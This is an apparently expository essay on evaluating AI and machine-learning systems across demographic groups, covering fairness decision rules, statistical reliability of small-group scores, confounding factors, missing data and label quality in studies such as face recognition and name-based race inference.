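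Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated levelling down with example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In their results, the gap between men and women narrowed because one sex's rate rose and the other's fell. For the Fairlearn examples, they first made the model more complex because the original code was less able to treat the groups differently. The results show that levelling down is easy to produce with ordinary tools, but not how often companies do it. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods reduced the gap by finding, on average, fewer of the true cases in every group.

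Anyone who reads only the gap can't tell whether it closed through improvement or damage. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize the field for reporting the difference between two groups without the two scores behind it. They still consider gaps useful as a warning that a system treats groups differently, as long as nobody uses them to decide which model to release. (Whether equal scores would amount to fairness is a separate problem.)

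### One point against thirteen

Maximin avoids pure levelling down, but it can still require a very bad trade, as two more invented systems with equally large groups show.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Worst-group score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 96 | 82 | | | |
| System M | 95 | 80 | 87.5 | 80 | 2 |
| System N | 82 | 81 | 81.5 | 81 | 14 |

Under maximin, N is better because its worst-group score is one point higher, but choosing N lowers Group 1's score by thirteen points. Harsanyi objected to this kind of trade, though it isn't levelling down, since Group 2 gains something.

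Minimax regret, which favored System K over System L, gives the opposite answer. M falls short of the best achievable scores by 1 and 2 points, and N by 14 and 1, so M is better by this rule because its largest shortfall is smaller.

Regret is reliable only if the estimate of the best achievable score is reliable. Suppose new training data would allow a score of 95 for Group 2. M's largest shortfall would then be 15 and N's 14, so N would rank above M although neither system had changed. A low estimate can also make neglect look acceptable. If nobody has collected enough recordings of a dialect, the best score anyone has reached for its speakers will be low, and a system that matches that score will have no regret for that group.

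### Floors, extra weight and tie-breaking

Other rules fall between the average and maximin. As before, sᵢ is the score for group i and wᵢ is its weight.

- **Floor plus average:** reject every system with any sᵢ below a minimum f, then choose the highest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ among the rest.
- **Power mean:** choose the highest (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₖsₖᵖ)^(1/p). When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the worst-group score. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean.
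- **Lexical maximin:** compare the worst-group scores. If they are equal, compare the second-worst, and so on up to the best.

The next table applies the rules to M and N and the original systems A and B. For A and B, it treats the better of their two scores in each group as the best achievable score.

| Rule | A or B | M or N |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A | M |
| Worst-group score | B | N |
| Smallest gap | B | N |
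| Lexical maximin | B | N |
| Floor of 75, then average | B | M |
| Harmonic mean | B | M |
| Minimax regret | B | M |

Most people would probably choose B and M. B scores slightly lower for the largest group but avoids a score of 50 for the smallest. M avoids greatly lowering one group's score to raise the other's slightly. The average fails to choose B, and maximin fails to choose M. The last three rules choose both.

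A floor is the easiest of these to explain and enforce. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose similar "minimum rate constraints" to make developers improve results for badly served groups instead of worsening them for others. Unlike a ranking, a floor can also rule out every available system. The weakness of a floor is its sharp cutoff. With a floor of 80.5 instead of 75, M would fail and N would pass. The floor should therefore be based on evidence about harm, such as how many missed cancers a screening program can accept, and not on the scores of systems already on sale.

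The power mean has no cutoff and turns the Priority View into a formula. Parfit says how much priority the worse-off should get is a matter of judgment, which here means choosing p. The harmonic mean (p = −1) is enough to rank B above A, 89.9 to 89.4. For N to rank above M, p would have to fall to about −39, so someone can give low scores considerable extra weight without accepting the trade of thirteen points for one. The results also depend on whether the mean uses scores or error rates. Scores of 95 and 80 look fairly similar, but the corresponding error rates, 5 and 20, differ by a factor of four.

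Lexical maximin fixes a small fault in plain maximin by breaking ties between outcomes whose worst-off groups fare equally well. In the cancer example, the worst-group score was 80 both before and after the developer made things worse for white patients, so plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. Parfit finds passages in Rawls that support preferring the equal outcome, being indifferent, and preferring the outcome where one group does better. He concludes that the last is Rawls's real view, which is also what lexical maximin implies. Shenoy and Martin set out lexical maximin for a society divided into economic classes, considering the worst-off class first and the best-off last.

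Lexical maximin still ranks N above M, because 80 and 81 aren't equal. An evaluator could treat scores within a point as tied, and M would then win on the second comparison, by 95 to 82. But such ties can make the rankings circular, because 80 ties with 81 and 81 ties with 82, while 80 loses to 82.

### Matching the rule to the decision

The case for protecting the worst-served group is strongest when everyone has to use a system and its mistakes are serious, as in emergency dispatch, border control and welfare payments. Users can't switch to a competitor, and people who do well under the system can't compensate those it harms. An agency buying such software should set a strict minimum standard for each kind of serious error and reject every system that falls short, even if that leaves nothing to buy. To choose among the systems that pass, it could use lexical maximin when the differences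 in the other scores are small, or a power mean when they are large.

A photo app or a writing assistant is different, because people it works badly for can choose another. For these products, it is reasonable to use the average, or a power mean that gives slightly more weight to worse-served groups, if the company publishes the group scores so that users can tell when to switch. The company should also keep testing the system for groups that have stopped using it. Someone choosing an app only for themselves doesn't need any of these rules and can compare the scores for people like them.

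Minimax regret suits cases where one group is harder to serve for reasons a developer can't change, such as the oldest patients in the hospital study. Maximin would direct most of the effort to those patients, while minimax regret would direct it to the patients whose predictions could improve most.

The moral argument mostly doesn't apply when the groups are kinds of task instead of kinds of people. A coding assistant doesn't have to be good at algebra or French translation, and a buyer who needs neither can ignore both scores. A minimum score still makes sense for a rare task if failure would hurt someone, as with the few HealthBench conversations about psychosis.

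## How reliable are the scores of small groups?

A minimum standard for every group works only if the group scores are reliable, and the groups that most concern people often have the fewest test items. With a few dozen items, chance alone can easily move a group's score by ten points. Chance also tends to lower the worst-group score and widen the gap between groups, which makes a system look worse for some groups than it really is.

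### The margin of error for one group

Suppose a system would get a share p of all possible items from a group right, and the test contains n of those items. The measured score will vary from one set of n items to another. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 80% on a group of 25 items, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the margin is about ±16 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so at the same accuracy it is about ±8 points with 100 items and ±4 with 400.

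Comparing two groups takes more data, because both scores are uncertain. The usual formula, with true scores p₁ and p₂, is:

Items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it exists, to 80%. For true scores of 85% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 items per group.

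Few tests have enough items per group to reliably detect small differences between groups. A 2,000-item test split evenly into 40 intersectional subgroups has 50 items in each. Two of these subgroups would have to score about 25 points apart, such as 80% and 55%, for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Real data rarely divides evenly into groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a sample of 5,000 hospital patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups in the sample had fewer than 25 patients. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 possible groups from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A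 test with 900 items for each group would need about 2.3 million items.

### When the usual interval fails

The formula for the standard error uses the true score, which is unknown, so evaluators substitute the measured one. If a system gets every item right, the standard error comes out as zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that even three correct answers are enough to prove the system never makes mistakes.

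Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Many benchmarks have categories with fewer than 100 questions. FrontierMath, a collection of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

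Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true score within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from that possible true score. For 20 correct answers out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%. For three out of three, as a chatbot might score on HealthBench's psychosis conversations, it runs from 44% to 100%.

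These methods are easy to apply. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for every subgroup. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, uses a different interval suited to small samples. Its categories contain between 7 and 39 tasks. If scores varied equally within each category, the interval for the smallest would be almost three times as wide as the interval for the largest.

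### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Each group's score is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low, but the worst-group score tends to be too low. An evaluator who takes the lowest of many scores tends to pick a group whose score was low partly by chance.

Suppose a system's true score is 80% for each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 items per group. On average, the lowest group score will be about 69% and the highest about 90%, a gap of about 21 points even though the system is equally accurate for every group.

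The next table shows the same effect for a single 2,000-item test, again with a true score of 80% for every group.

| Number of groups | Items in each | Expected worst-group score | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 78% | 5 points |
| 10 | 200 | 76% | 9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 72% | 15 points |
| 40 | 50 | 67% | 24 points |

Splitting the same results into more groups will therefore lower the worst-group score. Worst-group scores based on different numbers of groups aren't fairly comparable, and a developer can raise its score by merging some groups.

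Ranking two systems by worst-group score can be unreliable even when both are given the same test. Suppose system P's true score is 80% for all 20 groups, while system Q's is 85% for 19 of them and 70% for the last. P's true worst-group score is ten points higher. With 50 items per group, however, the expected measured worst-group score is 69% for both systems, so ranking them by it is nearly random. Any of P's 20 groups can score low by chance, while Q's lowest score usually comes from the group it really serves badly.

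One remedy is to split the test in two, find the worst group in one half and report that group's score from the other half. The selection doesn't bias the reported score, but when groups are small, the group that scores lowest in the first half may not be the true worst group.

A gap in published results can also mix real differences with noise. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured how often a model's predicted set of answers contained the true one. The gap between groups was 13.5 percentage points across 12 combinations of race and education, 5.0 across four racial groups and 2.7 across three levels of education. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to pooling dissimilar people. That is plausible, but noise would produce the same pattern, and these figures alone can't separate the two effects.

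### Correcting the measured differences

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the gap, the ratio of the best score to the worst, and the variance. In their simulations, all six overstated the true differences. They warn that a developer misled by this may retrain a model to fix a disparity that barely exists and make the model less accurate for everyone.

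The variance, which is roughly the average squared distance of the group scores from their mean, is the easiest to correct. On average, noise adds the mean of the groups' squared standard errors to it, so the evaluator can subtract that amount:

Corrected variance = measured variance − average of the squared standard errors

In the example with 20 equal groups, the measured variance is about 32 squared points on average. The squared standard error of each group (5.66²) is also about 32, so the corrected variance is about zero, which matches the true variance.

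Calculating a confidence interval for the corrected variance is harder. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the variance for each one. But the original results already contain noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the variance of each new sample, and call the result the double-corrected variance.

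They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people each. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| | All groups truly equal | Groups truly different |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Single correction | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Double correction | 99.7% | 94.9% |

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured how often it correctly identified the people who did. Without the correction, this rate seemed to vary clearly by race and by age. With it, the intervals for that variation included zero.

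That shows only that the data could no longer rule out the model working equally well for everyone. The corrected variance can replace the gap as a measure of inequality, but it can't replace the worst-group score because it doesn't identify the worst-served group.

### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator who tests each group separately is also more likely to get a false alarm as the number of groups grows. If 20 groups are truly equal and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 40 groups, it is 87%.

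The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies it when comparing each subgroup with all the other patients. With 40 comparisons, the correction raises the number of items needed to detect a difference between 85% and 80% from 900 to about 1,900 per group.

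*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict methods. Holm's method starts with the strongest result, relaxes the threshold slightly after each result that passes, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged results. The library applies either method to every comparison the user ran, which matters because people are tempted to count only the ones they report.

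Some auditors skip statistical tests and flag any difference above a fixed size, such as ten points. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show that this works badly when groups differ in size. They studied how often models gave each group a favorable prediction. In criminal justice data, the ten-point rule flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while their own test gave the same result every time. In census data, the rule missed a statistically clear difference for a large group because it was smaller than ten points.

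Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a system turns down 90% of all applicants, a group in which everyone is turned down needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant. With 34 members, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%, which is above the 2.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction.

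### Borrowing strength from other groups

Shrinkage is a way to get a better estimate for a small group by using the results of the others. The evaluator moves each group's score toward the overall average, and moves the least certain scores furthest. In one common version, σ is the group's standard error and τ is the typical true difference between a group and the average:

Estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (group score − average)

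Suppose the average is 80, τ is 5 points and a group of 25 people scores 60. If the evaluator takes σ to be 8 points, the fraction is 25 / (25 + 64) = 0.28, so the estimate is 74.4. For a group of 400 with the same score, σ is about 2 and the estimate is 62.8. The small group's 60 is more likely to be bad luck, so its estimate is closer to the average.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues developed a more flexible version in their paper on structured regression. They estimate a group's score from a list of its features:

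Estimated score = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature of the group and each θ is that feature's estimated effect. For the hospital patients, the features cover race, age band, sex and clinical facts such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. Each of the 32 intersectional groups also has its own feature. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other old people. It departs from that pattern only if the group's own data provides enough evidence.

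A technique called the lasso decides how much reason is enough, by choosing the effects that minimize:

Sum over groups of (estimated score − measured score)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the effects)

The first part rewards agreement with the measured scores, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The second part penalizes large effects. If λ is zero, the method returns the original scores, and if λ is very large, it gives every group the same score. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value of λ that best predicts data left out of the fitting.

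To check the method, they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions and treated the full set as the truth. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate group scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler kinds of shrinkage did nearly as well, but they lack a standard way to calculate intervals.

The confidence intervals improved less than the estimates. Ordinary lasso intervals are too narrow because the method deliberately accepts some bias, so Herlihy and colleagues used a special bootstrap. Their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. At best, that is like having 56% more data, or about nine Hispanic women over 80 instead of six.

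### When the assumptions fail

Shrinkage works well when small groups resemble the groups around them, but badly when a system fails a small group for a reason specific to that group, which is the kind of failure worst-group reporting is supposed to catch. If the group of 25 in the earlier example truly scores 60, an estimate of about 74 hides most of the problem. On the speech recordings collected by Koenecke and colleagues, structured regression pulled the highest error rates (for Black men) and the lowest (for white women) toward the middle. Evaluators should therefore publish the original score next to the adjusted one.

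The method also assumes that results are independent. The speech data has 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers, and software that gets one of a speaker's recordings wrong will probably get others wrong too. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate effects. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged the results for each speaker. In such cases, an evaluator should treat each person, not each recording, as one observation, or use standard errors that allow for clustering by person.

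A third assumption is that a single result is equally noisy in every group. This isn't true for right-or-wrong answers, whose variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. Herlihy and colleagues note that wrong noise estimates make their method less efficient but don't stop it from reaching the right answer as the groups grow. This offers little assurance about a group of six. They tested the method only on hospital and speech data and advise checking it again before using it on data with different characteristics.

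### Do smaller tests change the conclusions?

Small groups get even smaller when developers shorten a test to save money. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*. They tested three open-weight models on about 2,000 questions from the bias test BBQ and a similar number from BBQ-V, a version with pictures. They cut each test to as little as an eighth of its size and repeated the half-size and smallest versions with five different selections of questions.

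The half-size tests gave nearly the same overall results and used about half the energy. Average accuracy changed by between −0.32 and +1.28 points. Results on the smallest tests depended much more on which questions remained. For one model on BBQ-V, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five selections of questions was 0.82 points at half size and 2.91 at the smallest size. The standard deviation was larger at the smallest size in all 18 such comparisons.

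Sampling theory predicts that growth, since the spread between simple random selections would increase about 2.6-fold as they shrink from half of the questions to an eighth. The consistency across 18 comparisons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the selections overlap and several comparisons use the same answers. Small selections are a bigger problem for group scores. An eighth of the BBQ set leaves about 23 questions in each of its eleven categories, so at 89% accuracy the margin of error for a category is about ±13 points, compared with ±5 in the full set.

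El Kady and colleagues also looked at specific demographic groups, but call those results exploratory. Some groups had no questions left even in the half-size test, so it could not measure them.

Another way to save computing power is to store the model's internal numbers less precisely. With four-bit numbers, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on BBQ fell by 7.05 points overall and by between 4.35 and 12.78 points in each of the eleven categories. Each category's interval excludes zero, so the general decline is well supported. The largest loss was on questions about sexual orientation, but the study made 33 such comparisons across the three models without correcting for their number. The difference between Gemma's largest and smallest losses would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 55 pairs of categories.

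A split into two large groups gives firmer evidence. Gemma lost 14.4 points on the 1,000 questions whose text contained the answer and gained 0.3 on the 1,000 that nobody could answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL did the opposite, gaining 0.2 points on the first kind and losing 9.1 on the second.

### Reporting a group that is too small to score

An evaluator with little data still has to decide whether a system meets a minimum standard. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimistic rule, which passes the system unless the whole interval around some group's score lies below the standard, and a pessimistic rule, which passes it only if every group's whole interval lies above the standard. Both rules use one-sided limits, set 1.64 standard errors from the score.

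With a standard of 75%, the optimist would pass a group of 25 items that scored 60%, because the upper limit is 76%. The pessimist would fail a group that scored 80% unless it had more than about 170 items. The pessimist's rule can fail systems that serve small groups well, but it gives developers a reason to collect more data. Under the optimist's rule, more data can only expose a failure that the small sample hid. The pessimist's rule is the better choice for emergency dispatch and other systems that need a strict minimum standard.

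Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing model performance across groups, lets users set a minimum group size. A cutoff is reasonable for deciding which scores to rank, but groups below it should still appear in the published results, each with its number of items and its interval. The next table reports five invented groups this way, using Wilson intervals and a standard of 75%.

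| Items | Correct | Score | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% | Meets the standard |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% | Falls short |
| 25 | 20 | 80% | 61% to 91% | Performance unknown |
| 3 | 3 | Too few to score | 44% to 100% | Performance unknown |
| 0 | 0 | None | None | Not tested |

The intervals assume that the group labels are correct and the items are independent. "Performance unknown" is more accurate than "no significant difference", which many readers would take to mean that the system works equally well for the group. In their hospital data, for example, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in how often the model missed patients who were later readmitted. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

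## When does a difference between groups mislead?

More data makes a group's score more precise but doesn't show why the score is high or low. The system may really work worse for that group. Or the group's photographs may have been older than everyone else's, its members may face risks that no model could predict exactly, or the evaluator may have left out the hardest cases. Equal scores can also mislead if the data leaves people out or the groups are too broad.

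### Exploratory and confirmatory evaluations

Barocas and colleagues describe the choices behind a disaggregated evaluation, starting with its goal. An evaluator may want to know whether a difference exists or what causes it. The evaluation may concern particular people a system has already assessed, or anyone it might assess in the future. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and accounts for everything else that could affect the result, while an exploratory one only suggests what to investigate further.

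By this standard, most well-known evaluations are exploratory. Gender Shades, for example, did not account for age, facial expression, hairstyle or glasses, so it could not establish what caused the errors it found.

When results are embarrassing, outside evaluators are more credible than the developer, but they usually see only the system's outputs and often have less money. The test setting also matters. A laboratory test of a face scanner meant for an office door leaves out the lighting in the lobby and the guard who can override the scanner. A shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera would learn little from a test on well-lit portraits.

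Recruiting people and recording them under planned conditions gives the best data for a confirmatory evaluation. It is also the most expensive option, and it puts the work on the groups that systems already serve badly. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved software for people like them.

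### Older photographs

In NIST's 2019 test, face recognition software more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. Barocas and colleagues point out that NIST's report offers an explanation unrelated to race. The groups differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs, and faces change with age.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. The software misses 1% of photo pairs taken close together in time and 4% of pairs taken years apart, regardless of who is in them.

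| | Close together | Years apart | Mix of pairs | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1% | 4% | 80/20 | 1.6% |
| Group 2 | 1% | 4% | 40/60 | 2.8% |

Group 2's error rate is nearly twice as high only because more of its pairs are old. As in the comparison of systems C and D, the difference comes from the mix of items.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such a factor. The easiest is to use data that reflects the people and conditions the system will meet, and not adjust for the factor. The figures of 1.6% and 2.8% would then be the right forecast for an airport where Group 2's passport photographs are older, but they would be misleading if the photographs were older only because of how the test set was assembled.

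An evaluator can also hold the factor constant, for example by using only pairs taken close together in time. Both groups then have an error rate of 1%. But this comparison would give the same result even if the software missed 9% of Group 2's older pairs and only 4% of Group 1's. Barocas and colleagues give a real example. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light hides the difference.

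The most conclusive approach is to test a range of values for each factor and report each combination, or to use a regression model if the mixes differ between groups. This requires a label for every factor and enough data for every combination, and splitting the data makes small groups even smaller. It also fails when two factors always occur together. If everyone with glasses was photographed in bad light, no analysis can show whether the glasses or the light caused the errors.

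A difference between groups still matters when adjusting for another factor explains it. If software fails on hairstyles that mostly women wear, it serves women worse, even if the difference disappears after adjusting for hairstyle. Engineers need the adjusted figure to find the fault, but customers need the unadjusted figure to see how well the software works for each group.

### Unequal scores from the best possible model

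Sometimes groups would get different scores even from a perfect model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal diagrams to show when to expect this. One of the simplest is:

Group ↔ risk factors → illness

The single arrow means that the risk factors cause the illness in the same way for everyone. The double arrow means that group and risk factors are correlated because something unmeasured, such as living conditions, affects both, and that neither causes the other.

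Suppose 10% of low-risk people and 60% of high-risk people will fall ill. A model takes only each person's risk level as input and flags everyone at high risk.

| Per 1,000 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 400 |
| High risk | 200 | 600 |
| Will fall ill | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Ill people flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Healthy people flagged | 10% | 40% |

No model with the same information could be more accurate for either group. The groups' scores differ because high-risk people are harder to predict and Group 2 has more of them. Which group is worse served also depends on the score used, because the model catches more of Group 2's future patients but raises more false alarms among that group's healthy members.

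A developer could make accuracy equal only by having the model make 120 more mistakes per 1,000 people in Group 1, which is levelling down. The scores also can't show whether the underlying difference in risk is just. If polluted air made Group 2 ill, an accurate model would reflect that injustice, and equal accuracy would not undo it.

### When a better model breaks equality

The arrows can also run the other way, with an illness that causes the symptoms the model sees:

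Group ↔ illness → symptoms

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, half of one group and a tenth of the other had the condition, which caused the same symptoms in both groups. The next table, calculated from the simulation's settings, shows how well the most accurate model would perform with and without knowing each person's group.

| | Group with 50% ill | Group with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
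| Accuracy, group unknown | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy, group known | 84% | 93% |
| Ill people found, group unknown | 72% | 72% |
| Ill people found, group known | 84% | 46% |

When the model doesn't use information about which group a person belongs to, it finds the same share of ill people in both groups. Adding that information makes it more accurate for both groups, but it then requires stronger symptoms before it flags someone from the group where the illness is rare, and it misses more than half of that group's cases. Someone who compared only the shares of ill people found would conclude that the more accurate model was unfair.

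That conclusion might still be right, because accuracy gives a missed illness and a false alarm equal weight, and missing a deadly disease is worse than a false alarm. But the problem would then be the threshold for flagging people, which the developer could lower while keeping the better predictions.

### Checking what explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation. The evaluator chooses a characteristic that might explain a gap, then reweights everybody's results to match one group's mix of it:

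Unexplained difference = group's score − everyone's score, reweighted to the group's mix

Each person's weight is the share of people with the same characteristic who belong to the group. In the first example, Group 2 accounts for 400 of the 1,200 low-risk people and 600 of the 800 high-risk people, so the weights are 1/3 and 3/4. The reweighted population is 40% low risk and 60% high risk, and its accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. This equals Group 2's actual score, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap.

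The check can't show that a model is useful. A useless model that flagged nobody would score 80% for Group 1 and 60% for Group 2. Reweighting everyone's results to Group 2's mix would give 60% again, so the unexplained difference would still be zero.

Another check is whether, among people with the same predicted risk, equal shares fall ill in each group. If the useless model gave everyone a risk of 30%, it would fail this check, because the true rates are 20% and 40%. But a model that gave each person their group's average rate would pass without distinguishing between patients in the same group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend controlled evaluation alongside ordinary group scores. Comparing scores with the best achievable score, as in minimax regret, would also help.

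The choice of characteristic depends on the causal diagram, which nobody knows for most real data. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on census survey records from California, using one model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and another to predict who had public health insurance. Characteristics such as age and education explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income model than in the insurance model. Telling the insurance model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other characteristics had missed some relevant information.

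### People missing from the records

So far the data has represented the population correctly. If it doesn't, group scores can look perfect when the model is badly wrong.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups have an illness. Hospital records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only half of the ill people in Group 1 and a quarter of those in Group 2, perhaps because the others never saw a doctor. Pfohl and colleagues use these inclusion rates in a simulation. If each group has 1,000 people, the records contain 480 healthy people from each, 200 ill people from Group 1 and 100 from Group 2. The illness therefore appears to affect 29% of Group 1 and 17% of Group 2.

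A model trained on these records would learn those rates, and a test on more of the same records would confirm them. But the model would underestimate the risk for both groups, more so for Group 2. No analysis of the records alone could reveal the error, because the people whose data would show it are missing from them.

Selection does this much damage when inclusion depends on the outcome itself. If inclusion depended only on risk factors and group, the best model that used both would still predict the right risks, although its average scores would change. Wrong answers in the test data do similar damage. Barocas and colleagues warn that if nobody can identify how the data is mislabeled, the group results are meaningless, however careful the design.

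### Answers left blank

People can also drop out of a score because the system declines to answer. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied this with software that guesses race from names. Social scientists use such software in research on hiring, voting and citations. The study tested three language models and several traditional tools on 17,998 voters from North Carolina, where the voter file records the race each person reported.

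A tool's coverage is the share of people it labels. Its accuracy on everyone is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on the people it labels. The results by group for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, are below. The accuracy figures for white voters are calculated from the published totals.

| | Labeled | Right, of those labeled | Right, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic voters | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77% |
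| Asian voters | 70.6% | 88.9% | 63% |
| White voters | 32.5% | about 94% | about 31% |
| Black voters | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |

Haiku labeled only a quarter of Black voters and was right about two-thirds of those, so it labeled about one in six Black voters correctly (0.250 × 0.672 = 0.168). Among the voters it labeled, its accuracy was about the same for White and Hispanic voters, but among all voters, it was 46 points lower for White voters.

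A traditional tool that used only surnames correctly labeled 16.7% of Black voters, almost the same share as Haiku. It failed differently, by labeling 82.0% of them white. A blank is usually the safer failure because a researcher can see it and look for the answer elsewhere.

The choice of denominator also affects which tool looks best. Haiku was right on 89.3% of the voters it labeled, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity, but this apparent lead came from Haiku skipping hard names, whereas pyethnicity labeled everyone. On the voters that both labeled, pyethnicity was slightly ahead, by 90.0% to 89.3%. When Pipal and colleagues dropped pyethnicity's least confident labels so that it covered as many voters as Haiku, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

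The share of names Haiku left blank depended on the prompt. Adding the voter's county reduced its coverage to 31.1%, and with one wording it refused 99% of the names. These figures therefore apply to a specific combination of model and prompt, and may not apply to newer models.

### How bad labels distort other results

Missing labels are most harmful when they aren't random. In the study's voter sample, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which came from leaving out people it labeled "Unknown". It disproportionately gave this label to older Black voters, so the remaining Black voters were younger on average than those in the full sample.

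Wrong labels, by contrast, can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a system scores 90 for one group and 60 for another, but a fifth of the people in each labeled group really belong to the other. The measured scores will be 84 and 66, so the 30-point gap will look like 18 points. Pipal and colleagues found similar shrinkage for party registration. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, and the labels from every tool understated the gap by between 36% and 65%.

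An auditor who guesses people's race from their names could therefore easily miss much of a real gap in a system's error rates. A statistical method called BIRDiE did far better, with an estimate about one point from the true registration gap. It uses the probability that a person belongs to each race instead of assigning a single label, and it refines those probabilities using the outcome. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, names don't help predict the outcome. An auditor would have to justify that assumption for each new outcome.

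### Labels people didn't choose

Even perfect software couldn't determine the right label, because race and gender are social categories. Barocas and colleagues note that an official document may record a gender that its holder rejects. Inferring a category from appearance can produce the wrong label, and it can stereotype the group by implying that all its members look alike. Labeling visible features such as skin tone instead avoids part of this problem, but it reveals less about the groups that face discrimination.

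Using a stand-in for a group label also changes what a result means. Most of NIST's photographs had no record of race, so Grother and colleagues used country of birth and kept only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Country of birth is a sensible substitute, and it matters in its own right at a border. But a result for people born in East Asia may not hold for Americans of East Asian descent.

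People who label others often disagree or can't decide. An assistant who coded 300 academics from public profiles for Pipal and colleagues could not determine the race of 63. Pipal and colleagues also cite a survey in which every gender-inference tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary scholars. An evaluation that relied on those tools would have no row for nonbinary people, and its readers might not notice.

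Asking people which groups they belong to is more accurate and more respectful, but some will refuse. Barocas and colleagues stress that people may not want an evaluation at all, even one meant to help them. A data set that records who belongs to a vulnerable group can be dangerous, and accurate face recognition may threaten the group's members as much as faulty face recognition does. With photographs from the web, the photographer usually chose the license, and the people pictured may never have consented.

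Evaluators should accept those refusals, but they also leave data missing. If the people who decline differ from those who take part, the group's score will be wrong for the same reason as Haiku's age gap. Publishing how many people declined in each group, where that is known, would at least warn readers.

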